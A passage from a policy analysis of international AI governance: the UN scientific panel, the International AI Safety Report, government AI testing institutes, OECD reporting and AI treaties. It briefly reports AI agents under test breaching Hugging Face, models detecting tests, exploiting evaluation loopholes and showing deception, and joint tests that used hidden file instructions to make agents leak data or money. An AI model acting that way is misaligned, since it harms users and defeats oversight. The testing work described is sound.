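This evidence supports the claim that control is unreliable better than it supports any estimate of how likely a disaster is. A laboratory experiment can show that a model is capable of disobeying, but not how often it would do so in ordinary use. The lack of a guarantee reflects a gap in knowledge, which is a reason for caution but not a measure of danger. The report gives no probability of disaster, which would have been hard to estimate from this evidence.

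The evidence on concentration is simpler, because most of it consists of counts. In 2025, institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models, those in China 35 and those in the rest of the world 13. Private firms produced 91% of the total. Three-quarters of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters was in the United States and 15% in China. At some steps in the supply chain, a single company has at least 80% of the world market, as the American firm Nvidia does in the design of AI chips. Which models count as notable is a matter of judgement, and the cluster figures leave out secret ones, but such errors would have to be very large to change the conclusion that AI development is concentrated.

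The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI concludes that private firms make many of the decisions about safeguards, release and access, while most governments lack the staff to assess the most capable models. It cites a UN estimate that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the main discussions on governing AI.

Some passages come close to recommending a policy. The members write that agentic AI "demands action" and that companies need legal incentives to build safer systems. They call a UN-based platform for dialogue between developers, governments and scientists "one promising option". They also suggest that a Global Fund on AI may help poorer countries, a proposal Guterres was campaigning for, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Pushing For Global Consensus On Setting The Rules For AI* (2026). Although these passages are not instructions, a sceptical government could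 cite them as a sign that the panel favours the UN, which houses it.

### What the panel could not establish

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI gives a list of subjects on which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions.

Studies show that AI speeds up particular tasks, but the panel's members cannot say whether this will raise productivity across a whole economy. The forecasts they collected range from a gain in total factor productivity of under 1% over ten years to a scenario of full automation in which output grows tenfold and real wages fall sharply. The evidence on jobs also conflicts. Employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI fell by roughly 15% relative to others, while Danish data show almost no effect.

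The members are also unsure about biological and chemical weapons. Studies suggest that AI is lowering the expertise needed to make dangerous biological agents, but the extent of the risk and the conditions under which it could lead to a deliberate pandemic are still poorly understood.

The panel counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, from laws to companies' voluntary promises, and found little evidence of how well any of them work, so governments cannot use its report to decide which rules to copy. The panel plans a thematic brief on the effectiveness of these instruments.

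Existing research also has gaps in coverage. Economic studies cover mainly rich countries, large firms and formal jobs, and most testing of AI is in English. The panel may only synthesise existing research, so its work inherits these biases, and it has no money to commission the missing studies.

### Breadth and the military exclusion

The report covers seven domains in fewer than 60 pages, references included. Its subjects include crop forecasts, deepfakes, children's toys and the loss of human control. Pouget and colleagues had imagined the UN's broad assessment as a project of several years, with a separate, faster report on advanced systems. The panel attempted a similarly broad assessment in less time than they had imagined for the faster report.

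Signs of haste are easy to find in the report. The executive summary states that over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new since 1945, but the body gives the figure as roughly 60%, uses 1940 as the starting year, and limits the claim to the United States. This error does not undermine the main findings, but outside review would probably have caught it.

The report has good reasons to be broad. The resolution calls for opportunities, risks and impacts to be covered together, and most UN members have more immediate worries than the behaviour of frontier models. When the Assembly appointed the panel, China's delegate asked it to treat help for developing countries as a core issue, and Iran's asked it to listen to those countries. A report on catastrophic risk alone would have been less useful to these governments. The panel also calls the report preliminary, and announced in a July press release that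 the first comprehensive one would follow in 2027 (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026).

The military exclusion is harder to defend on scientific grounds, because the same model can find software flaws for a criminal, a hospital's security team or an army. The July report devotes two pages to such abilities, including a model's discovery of a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, but it does not cover their possible military uses. The panel reads the limit strictly and also leaves out the malicious use of chemical and biological technology where it concerns the military. The members can reply that the resolution gives them no choice. The limit probably also made it easier for governments to agree on the panel, since few would invite a UN body to assess their weapons. Even so, a government that relies on the panel sees only part of the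 risk from any technology with both military and civilian uses.

### The first thematic brief

On 21 September 2026 the panel published its first thematic brief, on the breach of the AI platform Hugging Face by AI agents that OpenAI had been testing. The incident had ended only in July, and an annual report would not have appeared until 2027, so the brief partly answers the complaint that a UN body must be slow. The panel was able to publish quickly partly because it released an "advance unedited version".

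*AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a brief by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, draws on disclosures by the two companies, an investigation by the independent testing organisation METR, and wider research, according to the panel's web page. The panel could not demand OpenAI's records or question its staff, so it would have known less if the companies had published less. Its members also observe that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to spot every emerging pattern.

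The mandate of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI does not include verifying claims by inspecting or testing developers' systems, a limit that is easy to overlook in the UN's own publicity. In the panel's July press release, Amandeep Gill, the UN envoy whose office coordinates the secretariat, called some of the report's conclusions "independently verified". The panel had done a useful review of published work. After the September brief, Guterres encouraged experts from frontier laboratories and government testing institutes to engage with the panel. This could bring it better information, but only from those who choose to take part.

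The brief makes no recommendations and gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control. It reviews methods from other fields, such as incident reporting in aviation, as options for governments. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI was more dramatic in its press release, declaring that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". On the day it appeared, several members urged calmer language. Joelle Barral, a member and Google DeepMind executive, told reporters that "investing in fear is not that helpful", according to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*. Bengio wanted people to separate what scientists know from what they can plausibly extrapolate, on which experts still disagree, and the brief does this better than its publicity.

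On the day the panel released its brief, 22 of the Assembly's 193 members responded to the same worries by adopting a declaration that AI must remain under human direction and control. Finland's president and Norway's prime minister led the effort. dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* reports that Guterres highlighted a call for states to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when AI crosses certain capability thresholds. The brief is very unlikely to have prompted the declaration, which was adopted within hours of its release, but it gave supporters of such an institution a scientific text to cite.

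### The Global Dialogue and the 2027 review

The Global Dialogue is the regular forum for governments to discuss the panel's work. It lasts at most two days a year, alternates between Geneva and New York, and takes place alongside other UN meetings to save money and travel. Companies, researchers and civil society groups also attend. Its agenda, set out in resolution 79/325, is even wider than the panel's and includes safe AI systems, human rights, open-source software and help for countries with little computing power.

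The first Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, less than a week after the panel released its report. Its co-chairs came from El Salvador and Estonia. The formal outcome of such a meeting is a summary that the co-chairs draft and governments do not negotiate or sign. Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance* describes the Dialogue as a discussion forum whose results feed into other UN processes. The Geneva meeting therefore could not make any of the panel's findings binding, even if delegates agreed with them.

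The second round should go further. The resolution instructs the next pair of co-chairs to hold consultations among governments "to agree on common understandings on priority areas" for governing AI internationally, which amounts to a mild form of negotiation. States could use the consultations to name the risks that most need joint action, or to endorse a common approach to testing. The result would not bind them, and a single paragraph of general statements would satisfy the mandate.

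The panel has no guaranteed role in these talks. Under the resolution, the co-chairs are to take into account the summaries of earlier Dialogues and contributions from other stakeholders, but the resolution does not mention the panel's report. Parties to the Montreal Protocol, by contrast, must review their controls using the evidence that their expert panels assess. The UN panel's findings can still reach the negotiators, since the panel presents its report at the Dialogue and the co-chairs may summarise it. The panel's next annual report will appear in time for the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, according to the web page for its *Preliminary Report*.

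Any common understandings will then go to a high-level review of the Global Digital Compact during the Assembly session that opens in September 2027. The Assembly may also use the review to decide whether the panel and the Dialogue continue, and on what terms. The panel's first 40 experts are appointed until February 2029, so governments could change or end the panel's mandate before those appointments expire.

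## The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report covers some of the same topics as the UN panel, but it is not based on a treaty or a UN resolution. It has no legal personality, so it cannot own property, employ people or sign contracts in its own name. The British government owns the copyright and provides the secretariat, and a research institute in Montreal pays the writers.

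The report began at the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where 30 nations agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks of frontier AI. Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio, who later became co-chair of the UN panel, to lead the work. According to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), Britain will provide the secretariat until the participating countries agree on a long-term international home.

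Most of the secretariat works at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. According to DSIT's *International Resource* (2025), a procurement notice from Britain's science ministry, the institute needs an outside organisation to find, employ and pay the writers. It uses Mila, the AI institute that Bengio founded. Mila received two contracts without competition, one worth £200,000 and a later one, for the 2026 edition, worth £720,000. In the notice for the smaller contract, the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety*, officials argued that for technical reasons only Mila could supply the services. This arrangement let the work start quickly, but the report depends heavily on the UK government and Bengio.

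### How writers settle a chapter

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the rules, which date from February 2024. They applied to the first report and its interim version, and officials were supposed to review them before any later edition. The 2026 edition follows the same broad pattern.

The Chair decides the scope and chooses the writers. For the 2026 edition, a team of more than 30 people worked under two lead writers and several chapter leads. The writers summarise existing research and do no experiments. They may cite high-quality work that has not been peer reviewed, so they can use much newer evidence than a panel that relies on journals.

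Outside specialists read the early drafts. The team then sends a full draft to three groups: the Expert Advisory Panel, whose members are nominated by governments and international organisations; senior researchers; and companies and civil society groups. The senior researchers for the 2026 edition included Geoffrey Hinton, who is prominent in warning about the dangers of AI, and Arvind Narayanan, a well-known sceptic of such warnings. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI also reviewed the 2026 draft. The writers consider every group's comments and adopt those they think appropriate.

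When experts in the wider field disagree, the writers must explain the dispute and the reasons for it. When members of the advisory panel object to the text, the Chair and the secretariat first look for wording that everyone can accept. If they fail, the Chair decides. Panel members then see a nearly final version, and any who still disagree may have their objections printed in a footnote or an appendix. Nobody votes, and no government can hold up a sentence as it could in an IPCC plenary.

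The Chair therefore has the final say over the report, including its wording. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the arrangement a little differently, stating that the whole team had full discretion under the Chair's leadership. The difference would matter only if Bengio, as Chair, and the writers disagreed.

Neither industry nor governments had a veto over the 2025 report, but both commented on drafts, and civil servants coordinated the edits. The UK government's claim that neither influenced the content therefore goes too far. The IPCC publishes its reviewers' comments, but the rules for this report don't require that, so outsiders cannot check what a company or a government asked the writers to change.

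Governments have chosen people with very different jobs for the advisory panel. In July 2025, according to the UK government's list of members (*International AI Safety Report*), France had nominated the official who coordinates its AI policy, China a professor at its Academy of Sciences, and Japan the chief technology officer of Sony. The UN had nominated its technology envoy, Amandeep Gill.

### Five publications in 21 months

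| Publication | Date | Occasion | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim report | May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit | A first survey of capabilities, risks and gaps in knowledge |
| First full report | January 2025 | AI Action Summit, Paris | Broad coverage, including bias, privacy, copyright and the environment |
| First Key Update | October 2025 | None | New capabilities and their implications for risk |
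| Second Key Update | November 2025 | None | Safeguards and risk management |
| Second full report | February 2026 | AI Impact Summit, Delhi | Risks at the frontier only, with new forecasts and scenarios |

The original plan was to publish two versions in 2024, but the second came out a month late. The Key Updates were added later. Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), an interview with the Chair, quotes the team's explanation that AI was advancing "far too fast for a single annual report".

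### Biological weapons, from edition to edition

Successive editions describe in increasingly serious terms the danger that AI could help someone make a biological weapon. *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (Bengio, 2024) found no strong evidence that AI systems at the time posed this risk. The few available studies had not clearly shown that AI helped more than an internet search.

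Eight months later, Bengio, Mindermann and colleagues (2025) cited new experiments in *International AI Safety Report*. An AI system had written plans for producing biological weapons that were sometimes better than those of experts with internet access. They also reported that one company had raised its rating of its best model's biological risk from low to medium, but added that a real attempt would still take considerable resources and expertise.

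By February 2026, AI systems had matched or beaten experts on some relevant tests, such as finding the fault in a virology procedure. Several companies had added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help.

The 2024 report looked for proof that the models were dangerous and found little. The 2026 report, published 21 months later, reported that developers could no longer demonstrate that their models were safe, which is a weaker claim than saying the models are dangerous. A written virology test cannot show whether a novice could do the work in a laboratory. The companies also chose the tests and decided what action the results required.

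In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues also warn that models now more often tell a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous ability could go undetected before release. Bengio told Transformer that several concerns, including early signs of deception and of models noticing when they are being tested, had been "only theoretical until this year". A reassuring result on biology is therefore weaker evidence than it was in 2024, even if the test itself is better.

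### Support without the United States

Twenty-nine countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN nominated members of the advisory panel for the 2026 edition. The countries included China, India and every G7 member except the United States. Publicity for the report usually gives the total as more than 30 countries and organisations, which is correct but easy to misread as more than 30 countries.

The United States was still on the list in July 2025, when its nominee was a Department of Commerce lawyer. Bengio has said that the American government commented on earlier drafts but declined to put its name to the final version. It gave no public reason. Later the same month it voted against the members of the UN panel, arguing that the UN was exceeding its mandate. That objection cannot apply to the report, which the UN does not run. So the two decisions may reflect a wider retreat from international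 bodies, though there is little evidence for this.

The report lost little information when the United States withdrew, because American companies still reviewed the draft and researchers at American universities helped to write it. The political loss is greater, because if an American official rejects a finding, nobody can reply that the government's own nominee helped to review the final text.

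Even for the other 29 countries, nominating an adviser does not mean accepting the report's findings. According to a disclaimer in the 2026 edition, the text does not necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it. The Bletchley countries asked for an assessment but made no commitments about how they would use it.

The report's future is only partly settled. Britain has promised to provide the secretariat but has set no end date or budget. According to the UK government's *International Resource*, Mila's £720,000 contract was due to run from June 2025 to 31 March 2026, so a third edition needs other funding. In a written answer after the Delhi summit, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, a British minister still described the UK as the report's secretariat, when the search for an international home was in its second year.

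### Who has used it

The report's clearest documented use is in planning research. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists research problems that scientists, AI developers and government representatives agreed on after a conference in Singapore. Its organisers drew the proposals from the International AI Safety Report and other recent attempts to rank research needs, then revised them over several rounds of comments. A government or funding agency that follows the list would be relying indirectly on the report. But Bengio, the report's Chair, sat on the steering committee, so this is partly a case of the Chair bringing the report's findings to another forum, as is the UN panel's citation of the report in July.

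Governments have publicised the report more visibly than they have acted on it. Peter Kyle, then Britain's science secretary, sent the first full edition to a parliamentary committee and called it a landmark for international collaboration, but did not name a policy it had changed. The Australian government's *International AI safety report 2026* (2025) is a web page that summarises the second edition and names the Australians who contributed. In the foreword to that edition, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote that it was intended to help shape national strategies. The Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report announced in a press release before the Delhi summit, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), that the findings would inform the discussions there.

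The report may still have influenced officials without any record of it. A civil servant who learns from it why safety tests are unreliable might write a better law without citing it. But no body of governments has to meet and respond to the report, so there is no regular occasion for such influence to become visible. Bengio expected the Delhi summit to produce informal coordination but no treaties.

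### A narrow report beside a broad one

The first full report covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage as well as the dangers of the most capable models. After consulting widely, Bengio narrowed the second to "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of what AI can do. He did this partly to complement the UN panel, which was to cover the broader concerns. Pouget and colleagues had proposed a similar division of work.

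The narrower scope allows more detail. The 2026 edition runs to about 220 pages, more than three times the length of the UN panel's preliminary report. Seven pages deal with biological and chemical risks, eight with loss of control, and some fifty more with how developers and governments try to manage risk. The report is more useful than the UN panel's to a regulator who needs to know whether a particular safeguard works, but much less useful to a health or education minister who wants to know what AI could do for a poor country, because it acknowledges AI's benefits but does not assess them at length.

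In practice the division of labour has not held. Both reports cover jobs, cyberattacks and biological weapons. In February, Bengio and colleagues described an "evidence dilemma" in which governments must either act on weak evidence or wait until harm may already have occurred. In July, the UN panel called nearly the same problem an "evidence challenge", according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The panel's September brief fell entirely within the other report's remit. It dealt with loss of control, which the panel defines as AI agents that humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop, according to the Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained*.

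This overlap is the best argument for merging the two. Few scientists know frontier AI well, and both assessments need their time. A small ministry may have no one who can tell whether two differently worded findings conflict. A merger would also give the International AI Safety Report the permanent home it lacks and bring its findings to all 193 UN members, most of which have no seat on the report's advisory panel.

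However, a merged report would need a single rule for settling the text, and the current rules differ a good deal. Bengio can publish a conclusion that some advisers reject, as long as he offers to record their dissent. The UN panel needs broad consensus among 40 experts. Governments would also have more reason to seek control over the merged text if they treated it as the only authoritative one. They did not adopt the council that the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposed for the UN panel, but they could reconsider it when they review the panel in 2027.

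That review is a practical reason to delay a merger. If the General Assembly let the UN panel lapse, the International AI Safety Report would be the only regular international assessment of frontier risks. If Britain lost interest in the report, the UN panel could be the only one left. For now the case for keeping both is stronger, because duplication wastes some effort, but a failed merger could leave governments with no detailed assessment.

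Having two reports also lets governments check one's conclusions against the other's, but only if different people weigh the evidence. Bengio leads both, so governments get less of this benefit than they might expect from two reports. Appointing a new chair for one would do more to restore it than any change to their mandates.

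## The network of government AI testing institutes and the OECD's expert groups

The UN panel and the International AI Safety Report depend on research by others. Government testing institutes can produce new evidence, because they employ engineers who run AI models and measure what the models do. Nine countries and the European Union have linked their institutes, or offices that do similar work, in an international network. The network has no powers of its own. Its members work under their national mandates, compare methods, run joint tests and write guidance for other testers.

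### From Seoul to San Diego

The network is based on a declaration that does not bind any government. In the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), leaders of ten countries and the EU expressed a "shared ambition to develop an international network". They wrote that their steps "may include" sharing information about models, monitoring incidents and creating tests together.

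The network first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members were, and still are, Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya is a member although it had not signed the Seoul statement. Germany and Italy had signed it but are represented only through the EU.

The network began as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Members confirmed the change after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Britain became the network's coordinator at the same time. British officials attributed the new name to evolving priorities, while the trade publication MLex's *International Network of AI Safety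 Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025) highlighted the removal of "safety". Britain and the United States had dropped the word from the names of their own institutes earlier that year. The network's work changed much less than its name, since it had concentrated on measurement from the start.

Some observers doubted that the network would last. *First steps for world’s AI safety bodies overshadowed by US, UK uncertainty* (Hersey, 2024) pointed to Britain's apparent reluctance to make testing mandatory and to worries about the future of the American institute. The American institute helped lead the first joint test but did not take part in the next two. However, the American standards agency NIST announced the network's agreed testing practices in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*, and British officials still listed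 the United States as a member in 2026.

| Joint exercise | Models | Subject | Who ran the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | Mathematics, reading comprehension, general knowledge in 14 languages | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore |
| February 2025 | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | Responses to harmful requests in ten languages | Singapore; Australia and Japan repeated parts |
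| July 2025 | Four main models, anonymised | AI agents: fraud and data leaks in nine languages, and hacking tasks | Singapore for fraud and leaks; the United Kingdom, the EU and Australia for hacking |

### One model, three scores

The first exercise shows most clearly why governments might want a network. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) reported that three institutes gave the same public tests to the same model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, and got different scores.

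One test, GSM8K, consists of school-level maths word problems. All three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step before answering. Singapore measured an accuracy of 89.9%, Britain 94.8% and the United States 96.4%. The teams then exchanged code and output logs, read the transcripts together and traced the differences to two settings. One was the limit on how many tokens (words or pieces of words) the model could write, since a model that reasons at length may reach the limit before it states its answer. The other was the code that extracts the final answer from the reply, which can cause a correct reply to be marked wrong if it extracts the wrong part. After the corrections, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%. The British score stayed 1.6 points below the American one, more than the margins of error would explain. The American and Singaporean teams had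 used the same eight examples, so the choice of examples may account for the remaining gap.

The second test, SQuAD2.0, asks questions about a passage of text, some of which the passage cannot answer. A model that invents an answer loses marks. Here the gap was larger, and nobody had made a mistake:

| Institute | Instructions to the model | Score (F1, a combined measure of precision and completeness) |
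|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Basic, with no examples | 73.3 |
| Singapore | Basic, with four examples | 77.5 |
| United States | Detailed and tuned to the test, with step-by-step reasoning | 82.7 |

The American team had spent extra time getting the best performance out of the model, which testers call elicitation. The British figure is closer to what a casual user would see. Both are legitimate measurements of different things, but a minister who received both figures could easily mistake the gap for a difference between two models. The amount of elicitation matters more when testing for dangerous abilities, because weak elicitation makes a model look safer than it is.

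The three institutes chose tests they knew were too easy for current models, because they wanted to study the process. They concluded that testers should settle and register their methods in advance and agree on how to report negative results.

### Testing agents together

The second exercise tested safeguards rather than ability. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts and had native speakers judge the replies. Safeguards were slightly weaker in other languages than in English, by at most about 10 to 15%. In some languages, including Malay and Kiswahili, a model would warn the user and then give part of the harmful instructions, so a tester who counted warnings would have recorded those replies as safe.

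The third exercise was the largest and dealt with agents. In the part that Singapore led, two models received 156 tasks in each of nine languages, and simulated tools such as file readers and payment systems. Some tasks were openly criminal, such as finding a fake passport. In others, the request was harmless, but a file the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send the user's private data or money to a stranger. A third group involved ordinary requests with a trap, such as posting a list of messages, one of which contained a password.

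The members divided the work according to what each could offer. France and Kenya contributed tasks. Singapore graded the English results, and Australia, Japan and Korea checked its grading. Institutes translated the material into languages their staff spoke and graded the results. Two further AI models also graded every result, so the institutes could find out whether software might replace human graders.

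*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng et al., 2026) reports that the better of two agents passed 46% of its tasks on average and the other 23%. These figures mix safety with competence. An agent passed a criminal task only by refusing it, but it failed some of the harmless tasks if it could not operate its tools. About 30% of harmless tasks in English ended in a failure of execution. Translation caused some execution failures, because a tool stopped working if a translator changed a name in the task but not in the tool. Each result also rests on a single run, and with 156 tasks a difference of two percentage points amounts to about three tasks. The institutes found no consistent pattern between languages, but the data could not have shown a small one.

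The finding about automated graders is firmer. *International joint testing exercise*, a summary by Britain's AI Security Institute, reports that one judging model disagreed with human graders about 23% of the time on average, and the other about 28%. In most languages the models were more lenient than the humans. When a task asked an agent to move money out of stolen accounts, both models classed the request as harmless. Automated grading is cheap and developers use it widely, so an error rate this high matters well beyond the network.

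Britain led the hacking tests. Its institute, the EU's AI Office and the Australian team ran two models on 119 computer security exercises, ten times each, while varying one setting at a time. Doubling the number of tokens an agent could use, from 2.5 million to 5 million, produced almost no extra successes. Faults in the test environment, such as missing files, appeared in 13 to 40% of the failed tasks, so the scores may understate what the agents could do.

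One result also shows a drawback of keeping the models anonymous. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, hurt one model but not the other. Seah and colleagues identify the affected model as Model E, but UK AISI identifies it as Model F in its summary. One of them presumably swapped the labels, and outsiders cannot repeat the test to find out which, because they don't know what the models were.

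Pairs of institutes have since followed up parts of this work. Singapore AISI and Korea AISI (2026) tested whether agents leak sensitive data during ordinary use, without any attacker, because the joint exercise had suggested that agents often fail to recognise which data is sensitive.

The members also wrote guidance based on what they learned. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists points on which they agree, including that testers should state their aims beforehand, read transcripts and publish estimates of uncertainty. A fuller document followed when the members met in Seoul in 2026. It is written for independent testers and covers the choice of tests, comparable settings, elicitation and record-keeping, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The network has not jointly judged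 whether any particular frontier model is safe, and its three exercises were not designed to do so.

### Access by agreement

Anyone can download Llama, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, so the first two exercises needed no company's permission. Testing a frontier model before its release requires the developer's permission, because the developer holds the only copy.

National institutes get this access through voluntary agreements. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. The agreements allow testing before and after a model's release, and developers may supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. These versions help testers find out whether a model that refuses a dangerous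 request could still fulfil it, which they cannot tell from the public version alone. CAISI had signed earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. MeriTalk reports that it has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, so the terms of access can change with the government as well as with the company.

The UK AI Security Institute also relies on developers' consent. The network has no agreement that would give all ten members access to a company, whereas IAEA inspectors have access rights under treaties. If a developer admits the British institute, the Kenyan one gains no right to see the model. Two institutes can work together if the developer cooperates with both. For example, Hersey reports that the American and British institutes jointly tested an Anthropic model in 2024.

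The founding texts let each member decide whether to share its results. Under the Seoul statement, governments may share information about models' capabilities, limitations and risks "as appropriate". The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement* uses the same phrase for research results and adds that members act in line with their own mandates. An institute that finds a serious flaw in an unreleased model therefore has no duty to tell the other nine. Its agreement with the developer and its country's secrecy rules determine what it may tell them.

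In practice, the members have shared methods, code, translated prompts and results on models that were already available. For harder cases, Canada's institute has proposed that evaluators be as open as possible about their aims and methods, but withhold material that would help an attacker, such as test questions on biological weapons or successful ways around a safeguard. Keeping test questions private also stops developers from training on them. This rule makes sense for publication, but it does not cover what one government should tell another in confidence, which is more urgent when a model is about to be released in both countries.

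### The OECD's experts and the Hiroshima reports

The OECD has a founding treaty and a permanent staff, which the testing network lacks, but its work on AI is also voluntary. Its expert groups bring together officials, company employees, academics and campaigners on subjects such as AI incidents, risk and future capabilities. The groups draft definitions and reports but do not test models. Government delegates approve the main papers before publication.

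In July 2024 the OECD merged this work with the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), which 15 founding members had set up in 2020 to support practical research. The combined partnership kept the GPAI name and began with 44 members, including Brazil, India and Senegal. The merger gave GPAI a stable home and the OECD a somewhat wider membership, which partly answers the complaint that the OECD is a club of rich countries.

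The OECD comes closest to monitoring companies through its reporting framework for the Hiroshima code of conduct, a voluntary code that the G7 adopted in 2023. The code sets out eleven actions for developers of advanced AI, including finding and reducing risks, reporting publicly and labelling AI-generated content. The G7 then asked the OECD for ways to monitor how organisations apply the code, according to the G7's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). In response, the OECD launched the framework in February 2025 as a questionnaire. Organisations answered 39 questions about their practices, and the OECD published the answers online.

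By 30 November 2026 the OECD's public register contained 60 reports, 25 from 2025 and 35 from 2026. Nearly half of the 2026 reports came from organisations that had also reported in 2025, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. Meta, xAI and Chinese developers do not appear in the register. The first round was open only to organisations based in countries that belonged to the OECD or GPAI, or that had adopted the OECD's recommendation on AI, and China met none of these conditions.

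The total number of reports is a poor measure of how much of frontier AI development the framework covers. Ten of the 35 reports in 2026 came from France, which chaired the G7 that year and had produced none in 2025. The organisations that have reported include the Paris transport operator RATP and a preparatory school in Korea. Amazon and Mistral AI, which both develop large models, were among more than 50 organisations that pledged in May to use a new version of the questionnaire, according to the OECD (2026). Six months later, neither had a 2026 report on the register.

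Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, read the first 24 reports, surveyed 110 people and interviewed some of those involved. They found that companies described safety tests but rarely gave figures, such as error rates, that would show whether their precautions worked. Most reports did not clearly separate what a company already did from what it planned to do. Some answers consisted largely of links to pages that the company could later change. The researchers attribute part of this to the questions, many of which asked whether an organisation did something rather than how it did it. Large developers under close public scrutiny sometimes gave less detail than small firms, despite having more staff to write the answers.

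The reports were also hard to compare. They ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen covered a whole company, one focused on particular models, and the rest did some of both. The second version of the questionnaire should help, because it separates model developers from firms that build applications or only use them. It does not address verification. The OECD does not review, screen or verify the reports, and warns that publication does not certify compliance with the code. The framework therefore relies on self-reporting, the mildest form of verification. A false answer would embarrass a company only if a journalist, an employee or a rival exposed it.

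Bogen and colleagues still see value in the exercise, some of which does not depend on outside checks. A company filling in the questionnaire can discover that nobody is responsible for a particular risk. Business customers can also use the answers to ask better questions before signing a contract.

### De facto standards and the countries outside

Supporters of such networks argue that they set de facto standards, meaning practices that others follow without a legal duty to do so. The best example is the OECD's definition of an AI system, which it revised in 2023. The EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention on AI both use nearly the same wording, so a definition from a non-binding recommendation helps determine which products a binding law covers.

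The evidence of influence is weaker for the testing network. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from an industry body whose members include several leading developers, cites the network's multilingual exercise. This shows that industry reads the network's work, but not that it has adopted it. Better evidence would be independent testers changing their methods because of the network's first full guidance, which it published only in 2026. Members also influence the network. The guidance builds on an earlier document from NIST, and the hacking tests used American code even though the American institute did not take part. Members with strong institutes may therefore be setting standards through the network more than they are adopting standards from it.

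This guidance could plausibly gain legal force through the EU's AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them with standardised methods that reflect the state of the art. The EU's AI Office, which enforces this duty, belongs to the network and helped to run the hacking tests. If the office treated the network's practices as the state of the art, American developers would have to follow them in Europe regardless of the US government's position.

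That prospect makes the network's narrow membership more important. Even if all 27 EU states count as members through the EU, 158 of the UN's 193 member states are outside the network, including China, India and every country in Latin America. Kenya is the only African member. Defenders usually argue that measurement methods need expertise more than representation, and that anyone can use published guidance for free. This is fair for statistical questions, since a token limit affects scores in the same way everywhere.

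The network's choice of what to test is less convincing. The institutes picked languages in which their own staff were fluent, so the two exercises on safeguards covered Telugu and Farsi but not Spanish, Arabic or Portuguese. Hundreds of millions of people use AI in those three languages, and their governments get no direct evidence from the network's results about how well the safeguards hold. The UN panel found that many of these governments also lack the staff to run the tests themselves. Kenya's part in the third exercise suggests a modest remedy. Kenya wrote ten fraud tasks and graded the results in Kiswahili, which required local knowledge and a small team but no frontier laboratory. Other countries could contribute in the same way without full membership, although they would still need a developer's consent to test a model before its release.

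## Two AI treaties: the Council of Europe convention and the World AI Cooperation Organization

The testing institutes and the OECD's expert groups work on AI without a treaty on the subject. Governments have negotiated two AI treaties, for very different purposes. The Council of Europe's framework convention places legal duties on states, but the only international body it creates is a conference where states discuss how they are carrying out those duties. The agreement on the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) creates a permanent organisation based in Shanghai, but its members appear to take on few duties beyond helping to fund it.

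### What the convention requires of public authorities

The Council of Europe is an organisation of 46 states that works on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It is separate from the European Union, although all 27 EU countries belong to it. Its members drafted the convention with the EU and eleven non-member countries, including Canada, Japan and the United States. The convention opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024, and countries outside Europe may join. The Council of Europe describes it as the first legally binding international treaty of its kind.

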